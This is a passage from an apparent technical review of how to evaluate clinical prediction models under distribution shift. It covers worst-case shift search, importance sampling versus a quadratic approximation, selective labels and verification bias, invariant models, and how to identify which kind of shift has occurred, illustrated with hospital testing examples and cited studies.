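The evaluator now looks for the δ that maximises the quadratic function while its length ‖δ‖ stays below a limit λ. Optimisation researchers call this the trust region problem. The function may curve upwards, which usually makes a maximum hard to find, but with a single quadratic constraint the worst δ satisfies

(μI − H)δ = g

for some number μ at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of H. A search through many dimensions thus becomes, in essence, a search for one number, and existing algorithms do it quickly. The limit need not be the same in every direction. An evaluator who thinks testing of the healthy is more likely to change can allow it to move further.

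If the log-odds of being tested can shift separately for the sick and the healthy, the limit λ = 0.5 still allows a change that hurts the crude rule. The worst such change raises the log-odds by 0.354 for the healthy and lowers them by 0.354 for the sick. The hospital then tests 34.4% of the healthy and 65.6% of the sick, and the error rate rises by 7.5 percentage points. Doctors can judge from those two testing rates whether such a policy is likely.

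### Three rounds of limits

Thams and colleagues suggest repeating that judgement after each search. The evaluator shows medical experts the worst policy in the set and the model's accuracy under it. If the experts find the policy unrealistic, the evaluator tightens the limits and searches again.

One example is a model that uses test orders and test results and predicts "healthy" for every untested patient. Its accuracy is 75% under the old testing policy. The shift function has one number for the overall change in testing and another for an additional change among sick patients.

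| Round | Limits on the shift | Worst policy found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Test all of the healthy and none of the sick | 16% |
| 2 | Additional change for the sick of at most 1 in either direction | Test nobody | 50% |
| 3 | Same change for everyone, with the overall rate falling by at most 20 points | Test 49% of the sick and 11% of the healthy | 69% |

The last policy is plausible for a hospital that has to save money on tests. But the limits in rounds 2 and 3 also exclude every policy that tests the sick and the healthy at the same rate, even though hospitals do screen everybody. Equal rates require an additional change of −2 for the sick, to cancel the original difference of 2 in log-odds. The same model would have an accuracy of about 61% if the hospital tested 90% of all patients, and about 56% if it tested every second patient, both well below the "worst case"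 of 69%.

The procedure also shows the experts how bad the result is before they judge whether the policy behind it is plausible, so they may be tempted to reject any policy with an alarming result. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) studies prediction sets when the distribution of a numerical outcome shifts by an unknown amount. Its guarantees hold only under a stricter procedure, in which the analyst fixes the range of shifts before seeing the calibration and test data. The paper adds that including the true shift in that range is "a substantive assumption, not a consequence of choosing a flexible family". An evaluator could partly follow this procedure by showing the experts the policies before the accuracies.

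### A test on artificial faces

Two parameters are easy to search by hand, so Thams and colleagues also tried a problem with 31, predicting gender from a picture of a face. They chose this task because classifiers may rely on features such as lipstick or baldness, whose link with gender can vary. They say they do not endorse gender classification as worthwhile in itself.

To know the true effect of every shift, they needed a data distribution they could change. They trained an image generator on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and specified how often eight attributes occur together with gender and with one another. They then used the generator to produce faces that matched this specification. The classifier was a standard image network, fine-tuned on 12,000 of these artificial faces. The 31 parameters shifted the log-odds of each attribute given its causes, such as baldness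 given age and gender, while the share of men and women stayed the same.

The researchers drew 100 evaluation sets of 1,000 faces each. On every set they searched for the worst shift with ‖δ‖ ≤ 2, once with the quadratic approximation and once by maximising the importance-sampling estimate of the error with a general-purpose optimiser. They then generated new faces under each shift to measure the true accuracy. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% before any shift to an average of 87.4% under the shifts found with the quadratic approximation and 88.9% under those found with the general-purpose optimiser. The quadratic approximation gave the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the optimiser.

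Of these shifts, the one with the median accuracy shows what the classifier relied on. Among its largest changes, the share of older women who are bald rises from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women who wear lipstick falls from 92.4% to 86.8%. The researchers also drew 400 random shifts of the same length, and none lowered accuracy as much.

Importance sampling did badly here mainly because of the search. On its own worst shifts, it predicted an accuracy of 82.1% when the truth was 88.9%. An optimiser that maximises a noisy estimate tends to choose points where the noise makes the result look bad. When the researchers used importance sampling only to score the shifts that the quadratic search had found, it was as accurate as the quadratic estimate. With wider limits it was much better:

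| Limit on ‖δ‖ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Importance-sampling estimate | Importance-sampling search: true accuracy | Its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

Searching with the approximation and scoring with weights gave the most reliable figures at every limit. But at the widest limit, the importance-sampling search found a more harmful shift, so this combination can miss the worst case.

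### Binary and continuous variables

The choice between the two estimates also depends on the kind of variable that shifts. Thams and colleagues compared them on a version of the hospital example that included age, repeating each estimate 1,000 times. When they changed the log-odds of testing, importance sampling stayed close to the true loss even for large shifts, while the quadratic curve became less accurate. When they shifted the average age, the importance-sampling estimates became highly variable.

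The weights explain the difference. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if doctors used to test 26.9% of healthy patients, no new policy can make a tested healthy patient count more than 3.7 times. The weights for a shift in the mean of a normal distribution have no such ceiling. Suppose X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator estimates its average after the mean moves by δ. With n records, the variances are

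importance sampling: [exp(δ²)(1 + 4δ²) − δ²] / n

quadratic approximation: [1 + 5δ² + (15/4)δ⁴] / n.

At δ = 1 these are 12.6/n and 9.75/n, a difference that hardly matters. At δ = 3 they are about 300,000/n and 350/n. The approximation has no bias in this example because the average is a linear function of δ. In another simulation, where the outcome and the inputs depended nonlinearly on the shifting variable, both methods underestimated the loss. Limiting the largest weights made the importance-sampling estimate less variable but moved it further from the true loss.

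If only the testing policy changes, an evaluator with plenty of records and only two or three parameters may do best to use the exact weights and a simple grid of values for δ. The approximation is more useful when many distributions can shift at once or when the shifting variable is continuous.

### Choosing the form and size of the shift

The variables that shift must appear in the evaluation data. In the face experiment, the evaluator can make bald women more common but cannot change what a bald head looks like, because no recorded variable describes that. The support is also fixed, so no shift can introduce tests for a group that the hospital has never tested. Thams and colleagues warn that if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes, the worst-case estimate will be too optimistic. Both of their experiments use simulated data, so the results do not show how often experts would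 choose the shifts well.

*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) uses a similar exponential formula to adjust prediction sets to a new distribution, and one of its simulations shows the effect of a poor choice of formula. In that simulation, the change in the outcome depended on one of the inputs, much as a new testing policy might affect the old more than the young. A formula that left out this interaction still produced sets that contained the correct answer 89.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. Including the interaction raised coverage to 89.9% and made the sets about 20% shorter. The mistake was therefore mild in that case and mostly made the sets wider than necessary. In the hospital, however, excluding policies that treat the sick and the healthy alike hid a drop from 69% to 56%.

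One way to avoid choosing a formula is to limit how much any probability can change. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for clinical trials by letting each outcome in a new population be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common as in the trial. The worst distribution uses only these two extremes and switches between them at a single outcome value, so a simple sorting algorithm can find it. The lower limit prevents any outcome from disappearing, whereas a worst-case subpopulation can exclude some outcomes entirely. These limits help only a little with test orders. With Λ = 3.7, the worst policy for the crude rule would still test 80% of the healthy and 20% of the sick.

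Other researchers fix the formula for the shift and vary its size. *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization* (2025) uses an exponential shift with a single parameter γ to calculate how a study's conclusion would change if a conditional distribution differed in the target population. Each value of γ gives a single answer, so a reader can see how large the difference must be before the conclusion fails. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) extends bounded shifts from predictions to decisions, such as which treatment to give. It lets several mechanisms change at once, and contrasts this with limits on the overall distance between distributions, which often allow a large change in one variable or another but not both.

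The size of the allowed change could also be estimated from data. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a method for clinical models, estimates a separate model for each of several past populations and for the current one. It treats mixtures of these models, plus some extra margin, as the plausible futures and trains for the worst of them. The limit is then based on past changes instead of a guess, although a policy unlike any in the past could still cause a change outside the margin.

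*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for survey respondents, suggests limiting the change in P(Y|X) based on how far P(X) has moved. It relies on an earlier empirical finding that P(Y|X) typically changes no more than P(X) does. This limit can fail, as in the switch to testing every second patient, which changes P(Y|X) but leaves the distribution of test orders the same.

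### Should a model ignore test information?

A developer who worries about testing policy could build a model whose predictions don't depend on it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that features that cause the outcome stay predictive when circumstances change, whereas shortcuts that happen to work in one place may fail. In the hospital, age affects disease but a test order does not, so a model based on age alone performs equally well under every testing policy, and the developer doesn't have to guess how much the policy might change.

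But such a model discards useful evidence. Thams and colleagues compare an age-only model with one that uses age, test orders and results, under shifts that change the log-odds of testing by the same amount for everyone. For shifts of up to 1.5 in either direction, which multiply or divide the odds of a test by as much as 4.5, the full model has the lower worst-case loss. The age-only model does better only if testing falls drastically. A developer who expects moderate changes but chooses the age-only model would therefore sacrifice performance for protection that the hospital doesn't need.

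This comparison assumes that doctors keep favouring the sick to the same degree. The two-variable simulation shows what happens when that degree changes. The table compares the model from the three rounds with the surgery estimator, which uses test results but removes the testing policy from the calculation. The surgery estimator gives untested patients a risk of 50%, so half of its guesses about them are right.

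| Testing policy | Model that uses orders | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 75% | 60% |
| Worst case in round 3 | 69% | 56% |
| Every second patient | 56% | 60% |
| 90% of everyone | 61% | 67% |
| All of the healthy, none of the sick | 16% | 60% |

The ordinary model is far better while doctors test mainly people who seem ill, and somewhat worse once testing becomes routine. Accuracy also understates the model's problem under routine testing, because its risk estimates still reflect the old policy. This matters if doctors use the estimates themselves to decide on treatment.

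Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) review the benchmark literature in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* and report that ordinary training frequently outperforms invariant methods on realistic data. They give two reasons. Researchers often cannot tell from the available data which features are invariant, and even known invariant features may predict poorly. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from its causes and ignores all symptoms. If one symptom behaves the same way in both populations, a model that includes it is just as stable and may be more accurate.

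Whether a relationship is invariant is also hard to check. Thams (2022), in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, a doctoral thesis that includes the work on parametric sets, describes the stability of causal relationships as an assumption, though an appealing one. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that for models that summarise health records, comparing hospitals can't establish whether a relationship is invariant. Two hospitals can differ in outcomes among patients with the same summary even if the biology is identical, because the summary loses information and the hospitals treat different mixes of patients. In one worked example, the gap is 9.6 percentage points. Agreement between hospitals does not prove that the biology is the same either, since differences can cancel out.

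Shahin and colleagues show that suitable measurements can solve the problem. It is sufficient to have a test that captures everything about the patient's physiology that matters for the outcome, provided every hospital performs it in the same way. Using measurements that staff take from every patient also removes the influence of test ordering. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) examines a further difficulty with models that depend on tests that only some patients receive. Each set of required inputs is available for a different group of patients, so a model developed on patients who had a certain test may not suit everyone for whom the hospital wants predictions.

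Some methods aim for a middle ground between the two extremes. Anchor regression, for linear models, minimises the worst-case error over shifts of a limited size. Thams and colleagues show that their quadratic approximation is exact in this setting, so the audit and the training method use the same worst case. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) presents a method that moves gradually from ordinary regression towards a causal model. In one of its illustrations, most of the improvement comes from the first small steps. Such methods still need data that show how the model responds to the shift. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies linear models that may meet shifts in directions absent from the training data. In those directions, the data fit several possible models with different worst-case errors, so the developer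 can only guard against the largest of these errors.

A few labelled cases from the new hospital may be more useful than any of these precautions. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with a list of candidate models, some of which may be invariant, and ask how many new cases it takes to choose well among them. Halving the difference in error between the candidates doubles the number of cases needed. Large shifts tend to make this difference large, and a small sample is then enough to identify the better model. When the difference is too small for the sample size, no method can reliably identify the better candidate, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

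## What if outcomes are known only for people who were tested?

Every calculation so far has used records of who was sick, including among patients who never had the laboratory test. The test was an input to the model, and the diagnosis came from a separate source. For many diseases, however, the test itself provides the diagnosis. Doctors confirm many cancers by biopsy, for example, so a patient without a biopsy has no confirmed outcome. The evaluation data then include only people whom doctors chose to test, and a model's accuracy among them may differ from its accuracy among all patients. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. They also occur in lending, where a lender learns whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan.

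The same test result can be an input to one model and the outcome that another predicts. A model that predicts death might use a blood test for troponin, a marker of damage to the heart muscle, as one of many inputs. If a patient never has the test, the evaluator can still check the prediction against whether the patient died. But if a model predicts a high troponin level, the evaluator can't check its prediction for a patient who was never tested.

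### A model that seems to miss almost nobody

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are sick. A model flags 70 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 70%, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is 90%. Doctors test 90% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others, and the test is always right.

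| | All patients | Tested patients | Tested patients, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, sick | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Flagged, healthy | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Unflagged, sick | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Unflagged, healthy | 810 | 81 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 95.5% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Among the tested patients, 66 are sick and the model flagged 63 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 95.5%. Most of the sick patients the model missed were never tested, so they are absent from the data. The last column weights each tested patient by the inverse of their group's testing rate (1.11 for flagged patients and 10 for the rest), which recovers the true figures.

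A change in testing policy also changes the model's apparent sensitivity and specificity. If the hospital began testing half of all patients at random, apparent sensitivity would fall from 95.5% to 70% and apparent specificity would rise from 50% to 90%. Staff tracking these numbers might conclude that the model had started to miss more patients, although it would be working as before.

If O = 1 now means that a patient had the test that establishes Y, the distribution among tested patients is

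P(X,Y|O=1) = P(X,Y) P(O=1|X,Y) / P(O=1).

When the testing rate depends only on the recorded inputs, outcomes are missing at random, and the difference between tested patients and all patients is a covariate shift. Inverse weighting is then a form of input reweighting.

### When doctors notice what the record omits

Now suppose that doctors also respond to signs that nobody records. Among patients without a flag, they still test 10% of the healthy ones, but they test 40% of the sick ones, which is 12 people instead of 3. The evaluator sees that 93 of the 840 unflagged patients (11.1%) had a test, and counts each of those 93 about nine times. The 12 sick patients become 108, and the estimated sensitivity is 70/178, or about 39%.

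The true sensitivity is still 70%. Without the correction, the evaluator would have calculated 63/75, or 84%, so the correction more than doubles the error.

The right weights for unflagged patients would be 2.5 for the sick and 10 for the healthy. These are joint weights, like the ones that worked when the test was an input and the records contained everyone's diagnosis. Calculating them here requires knowing how many untested people are sick, and the evaluator doesn't know that.

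### Verification bias in medical research

Medical researchers studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. They usually want to know how well a cheap or harmless "index test" agrees with a "reference standard", the best available way to establish whether a patient has the disease. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the reference standard result is often missing for some patients. They call the resulting error partial verification bias, also known as work-up bias or referral bias.

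Outcomes can be missing for several reasons. When doctors use a PET scan to look for the spread of oesophageal cancer, they can take a biopsy only from a spot that shows up on the scan. Angiography for a blood clot in the lung carries a risk of serious complications, so doctors consider it unethical for patients who probably have no clot. Sometimes the reason is unknown, as in one prostate cancer study where 145 of 1,000 men qualified for the reference standard but 54 of those 145 did not receive it.

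Colin Begg and Robert Greenes developed an early correction. It takes the share of sick people among tested patients with a given index result and applies that share to everyone with the same result. In the flagged-patient example, 63 of the 144 tested patients with a flag are sick, so the method estimates that 70 of all 160 flagged patients are sick, the same estimate as inverse weighting. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Among only those who had a biopsy, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. After the correction, the figures are 57% and 91%.

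Some measures need no correction if testing depends only on the index result. In the example, 43.75% of flagged patients are sick, both among those tested and among all flagged patients. This is no longer true when doctors also use other signs to decide whom to test. When the example includes unrecorded signs, 87% of tested patients without a flag are healthy, compared with 96% of all unflagged patients.

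De Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation when several recorded facts influence who gets the reference standard. It fills in each missing outcome several times with plausible values based on similar patients, then combines the results so that the final uncertainty accounts for the missing outcomes. They stress that the method still requires the reasons for testing to be recorded, and that no one can confirm this from the data.

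Many studies have overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Even a valid correction can be very imprecise, because it often depends on a handful of missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, 40 people with a normal scan had a biopsy. If two of them had cancer, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if one did, it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, where 10% had the disease and 10% received the reference standard test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of about 100 people who all received the reference standard test would have been as precise.

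Researchers sometimes use a weaker reference standard for patients who did not have the main test. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can straighten an injured elbow can safely go without an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it had an X-ray, and the others were supposed to get a telephone call after 7 to 10 days instead. However, 181 of the others had an X-ray anyway. De Groot and colleagues assumed that these 181 were a random sample of everyone who could straighten their elbow, and used them to correct the results. Among patients who could straighten their elbow, the corrected share without a fracture was below the 97% that the study's researchers wanted for safety. If the assumption holds, the telephone calls missed some fractures that an X-ray would have shown, though some of these may have needed no treatment.

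### Selective testing and a new hospital

A developer may also want to know how a model will perform at a second hospital, where the patients are different and nobody has recorded outcomes yet. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for selective testing and covariate shift together. In their setting, the evaluator has the inputs for all patients at both hospitals, but outcomes only for tested patients at the first.

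The method rests on four assumptions. At the first hospital, testing is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same inputs. P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals. Every kind of patient at the first hospital has at least some minimum chance of a test. Finally, there is a limit on how much more common any kind of patient can be at the second hospital than at the first. If P and Q are the distributions at the two hospitals, the expected loss at the second is then

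E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[ w(X) × O/e(X) × ℓ ], where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) and e(x) = P(O=1|X=x).

The weight w corrects for the different patients, and 1/e corrects for the testing policy. Suppose the model in the flagged-patient example moves to a hospital where it flags 32% of patients instead of 16%. It misclassifies 56% of flagged patients and 3.6% of unflagged ones, so its error rate rises from 12% to 20%. The error rate among tested patients at the first hospital is 37%, and correcting only for testing gives 12%, the first hospital's overall error rate.

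Multiplying two sets of estimated weights can make the result highly variable. Ulichney and Coston therefore first train a second model, μ̂(x), to predict the loss from the inputs of tested patients. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients and then use the weights only to correct its errors. Their estimator is equivalent to

R̂_Q = (1/n_Q) Σ μ̂(xⱼ) + (1/n_P) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) × Oᵢ/ê(xᵢ) × (ℓᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ)),

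where the first sum covers the n_Q patients at the new hospital and the second covers the n_P patients at the old one. Untested patients have O = 0 and add nothing to the second sum. The estimate converges to the right answer if either the predicted losses or both sets of weights do. It also has valid confidence intervals if all the estimated functions improve fast enough, with errors that shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size.

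Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they simulated outcomes for real patients, so they knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and a lower chance of a recorded outcome. The new estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its typical error was also among the lowest, although a method that corrects only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and a method that corrects only for selective labels did about as well at another.

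The second experiment used real outcomes, including high troponin and low blood oxygen, which were known only if a doctor had ordered the test. For low blood oxygen at one hospital, correcting only for selective labels gave a much lower estimate of the model's error than the new method did. Nobody can check which estimate is right, because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown. The first assumption is also doubtful here, because doctors order a troponin test for reasons such as chest pain, and the inputs included only demographics, admission details and the type of intensive care unit.

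Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that unrecorded signs of severity would violate this assumption. In a simulation where an unrecorded variable affected both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as the variable's influence grew. The new estimator was among the best under mild and moderate violations, but all the methods became unreliable when violations were large.

### Random testing

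A hospital can remove the influence of unrecorded signs by testing some patients chosen at random, regardless of what their doctors think. In the flagged-patient example, a random tenth of the unflagged patients would be 84 people, about three of them sick. Multiplying three by ten gives an estimate of 30 missed patients and a sensitivity of 70%. This works only if nearly everyone chosen agrees to the test, since people who feel ill may be more willing. The estimate would also be imprecise, because one fewer sick person in the sample would raise it to 78% and one more would lower it to 64%.

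Offering the test to everyone is more expensive but more informative. *Operating characteristics of prostate specific antigen in men* describes how the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial did this with biopsies to evaluate the PSA test. The trial followed 18,882 healthy men for seven years. During that time, doctors recommended a biopsy if a man's PSA rose above 4.0 or a physical examination was abnormal, and at the end they recommended one to every man without a cancer diagnosis. According to HealthDay's *PSA testing for prostate cancer is tricky*, a PSA threshold of 4.1 detected only 20.5% of the cancers. If only men above the threshold had received a biopsy, every known cancer would have been above it, and the apparent sensitivity would have been 100%. Some men may have declined the final biopsy, so the trial reduced verification bias but may not have removed it.

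### A known prevalence

We can also learn a lot about the untested from the overall share of people who are sick. In the hospital where doctors respond to unrecorded signs, the test results alone tell us only that anywhere from none to all of the 763 untested patients could be sick, and the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 8% to 87%. If we also know that 10% of all patients are sick, then the total is 100. These include the 63 flagged patients who tested positive and at most 16 flagged patients who weren't tested, so the sensitivity must be between 63% and 79%.

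If we also assume that doctors test flagged patients at the same rate whether they are sick or healthy, we can estimate that 70 flagged patients are sick, which gives exactly 70%. However, an error in the prevalence directly affects the result. If the evaluator believed that 15% of patients were sick, the estimate would be 47%. A national prevalence figure may be wrong for a particular hospital, because its patients may be sicker than the general public.

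### Limits on how doctors choose

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, combine a known prevalence with an assumption about doctors' expertise. In their model, each patient has a risk score r that depends on the recorded features X and on unrecorded signs U:

r = Xᵀβ + U

P(Y=1) = σ(r)

P(O=1) = σ(αr + Xᵀγ).

As before, σ turns log-odds into a probability. The number α measures how strongly testing follows risk, and γ covers everything else that affects who gets tested, such as screening rules or unequal access to care. The "expertise constraint" sets γ to zero for at least one feature. For example, a woman's height may affect her risk of cancer, but two women with the same risk should be equally likely to be tested, whatever their heights.

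Without such constraints, a closely related model can separate the effects of risk and testing only because of the mathematical forms that the researchers assume. Balachandar and colleagues prove that fixing one unknown value cannot, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise, and usually makes them more precise. The theorem applies to values consistent with the data, so it does not rule out errors from a wrong prevalence. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate.

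The case study covers 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall prevalence at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among women without a mammogram. They assumed that race, deprivation, genetic risk and age could affect testing in ways unrelated to risk, but that other features, such as height, could not.

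Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest fifth. For untested women, the researchers used diagnoses at a later visit, which only some of them attended, and the corresponding rates were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both groups, similar to established models with comparable inputs. Women with high estimates for the unrecorded signs were about twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer (15.6% versus 7.5%), which the researchers had deliberately left out of the inputs.

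Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls, contrary to other medical evidence. Britain invites women for routine screening from age 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are unusual and tend to have a higher risk than others their age. The constraint prevented the model from assigning a similar risk to untested young women, and the false decline disappeared.

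These checks show that the model can rank women by risk, including some who had no mammogram during the study. They provide less evidence about the level of risk among untested women, because the estimate of that level depends heavily on the assumed 2%. The women who came back for a later visit may also differ from those who did not.

### When untested patients count as healthy

Many developers fill in missing outcomes by recording every untested patient as healthy. In the flagged-patient example, before doctors respond to unrecorded signs, this gives an apparent specificity of 89.6%, close to the true 90%. But apparent sensitivity stays at 95.5%, because the 27 sick patients with neither a flag nor a test are recorded as healthy and so count as correct predictions. The model therefore seems excellent on both measures.

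Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examine what happens when doctors also test some groups more than others. They call a difference in overall testing rates "disparate censorship", and use "undertesting" for cases where one group is tested less than another at the same level of risk. If doctors tested a second group of 1,000 similar patients half as often, the records would show 33 sick people instead of 66, although 100 people in each group are sick. A model trained on such records could underestimate the second group's risk. Doctors who relied on the model might then test that group even less, which would make the next records more misleading.

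Chang and colleagues also show that undertesting does not always make a model less accurate for one group than for another. If two groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk for given inputs, the model performs equally well on both, because the inputs do not distinguish them. If the groups differ only in their inputs, a gap in accuracy appears when doctors undertest the higher-risk group and miss cases. In their simulations, undertesting the lower-risk group produced only a small difference in AUROC, at most 0.01. If the risk for given inputs differs between the groups, the result depends on whether the untested patients are the ones at lowest risk in each group. The proofs require that the inputs separate the sick from the healthy perfectly, which real medical data rarely do.

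The researchers then compared testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, for 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. Chang and colleagues say this does not prove undertesting, because the groups may have had different medical needs. With so many admissions, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

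A follow-up paper, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024), proposes a method for training on such data without accepting every "healthy" label as true. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating the hidden outcomes and refitting the model to those estimates.

### Comparing groups

Evaluators often calculate a model's performance separately for each racial, ethnic or other group and treat any difference as a sign of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that such comparisons can be invalid when the data are selective. For example, the model in the flagged-patient example might have a sensitivity of 70% in two groups, but doctors test the first group according to the flag alone and also respond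 to unrecorded signs in the second. The apparent sensitivities would then be 95.5% in the first group and 84% in the second. Inverse weighting, the standard correction, would change them to 70% and 39%, widening the apparent gap from 11.5 to 31 percentage points when there is no true gap.

Pfohl and colleagues work out what would happen to an ideal model, one that gives the true risk in the selected data for each combination of inputs and group. The result depends on what determines who enters the data:

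| Selection depends on | Scores in the full population |
|---|---|
| Inputs only, or group only | Correct for everyone |
| Outcome only | Wrong, but equal scores still mean equal risk in every group |
| Outcome and either group or inputs | Wrong, and equal scores can mean different risks in different groups |

In one of their simulations, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, in both groups. This doubled the odds of the outcome in the data, so a person with a true risk of 20% would get a score of 33%. In another, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. A person with a true risk of 20% would get a score of 13.5% in the first group and 7.2% in the second. An evaluator with only the selected data could not detect these errors, because both scores would be correct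 within those data.

Comparing a model's performance between groups is difficult even with complete data. Pfohl and colleagues show that even an ideal model generally performs differently in groups with different rates of illness. They suggest weighting the whole population to match each group's inputs, outcomes or risk scores before comparing performance, to check whether differences in these explain the gap. But this method also needs an explicit assumption about how people entered the data. A hospital that tests one group less often would therefore need to find out why before interpreting a difference in the model's performance.

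## Can data show which kind of shift has occurred?

A hospital sees how its records have changed long before it knows the new patients' outcomes. Suppose that the share of patients with a test order rises from 50% to 90%, and nobody has recorded any new diagnoses yet. The hospital may be admitting more patients who arrive with an order and who are as likely to be sick as tested patients always were. Or its doctors may have started to test nearly everybody. The crude rule keeps its old accuracy in one case and does no better than chance in the other:

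| | More patients arrive with an order | Doctors test 90% of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a test order | 90% | 90% |
| Patients who are sick | 68.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the crude rule | 73.1% | 50% |

The test-ordering records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two. They do rule out an ordinary epidemic, because if only the share of sick patients had changed, the overall testing rate could not exceed 73.1%, the old rate among the sick. If the hospital also knows from another source that half of its patients are still sick, the rule's accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%, however the doctors now choose whom to test.

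Suppose an evaluator knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the old setting, and the exact distribution of inputs in the new one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the evaluator can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if a further assumption leaves a single possible P(Y|X) there. Covariate shift and label shift are both such assumptions, but the same inputs can fit either one, and the two generally imply different error rates. No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data therefore works for every kind of shift.

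Such methods can still do well on the shifts that researchers usually test. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The method then uses the share of new cases above the threshold as its estimate of the new accuracy. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it would fail at the hospital that switches to testing every second patient, because the inputs there look exactly as they did before.

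### What the test results add

If more patients arrive with an order, the average result among tested patients stays at 0.23. If doctors test 90% of all patients, half of those tested are sick. Results average 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy, so the overall average falls to 0. The test results can therefore be used to distinguish the two explanations without any new diagnoses.

This calculation treats the new results as a mixture of results from sick and healthy patients and works out the proportions. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) studies such estimates, which assume label shift. In the hospital, this means that tested patients with the disease must have the same distribution of results as before. If the laboratory recalibrated its equipment so that every result came out 0.23 lower, the average would also be 0, but 73.1% of tested patients would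 still be sick. The new policy could also break the assumption, because doctors who test everybody will find sick patients with few signs of illness, whose results may be closer to normal.

The results also give no information about the tenth of patients who still go untested. All of them could be sick or none of them, so with an average result of 0, the crude rule's accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) considers shifts in which the outcome and a few inputs change together, while the remaining inputs keep their distribution given those variables. An evaluator can recover the new outcome distribution if the distribution of the remaining inputs differs enough between combinations of the variables that changed. This condition fails for untested patients because they all have the same blank result,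 whether sick or healthy. A temperature reading from every patient could supply the missing information, provided that the distribution of temperatures within each group, sick and healthy, stayed the same as before.

In medical imaging, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method that, without labels, classifies a shift as a change in how common a disease is, a change in the images themselves, or both. The researchers report that it works on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The method still only chooses among these three options, and the result by Garg and colleagues implies that any such list rests on assumptions about what could have changed.

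### Comparing outcomes from both periods

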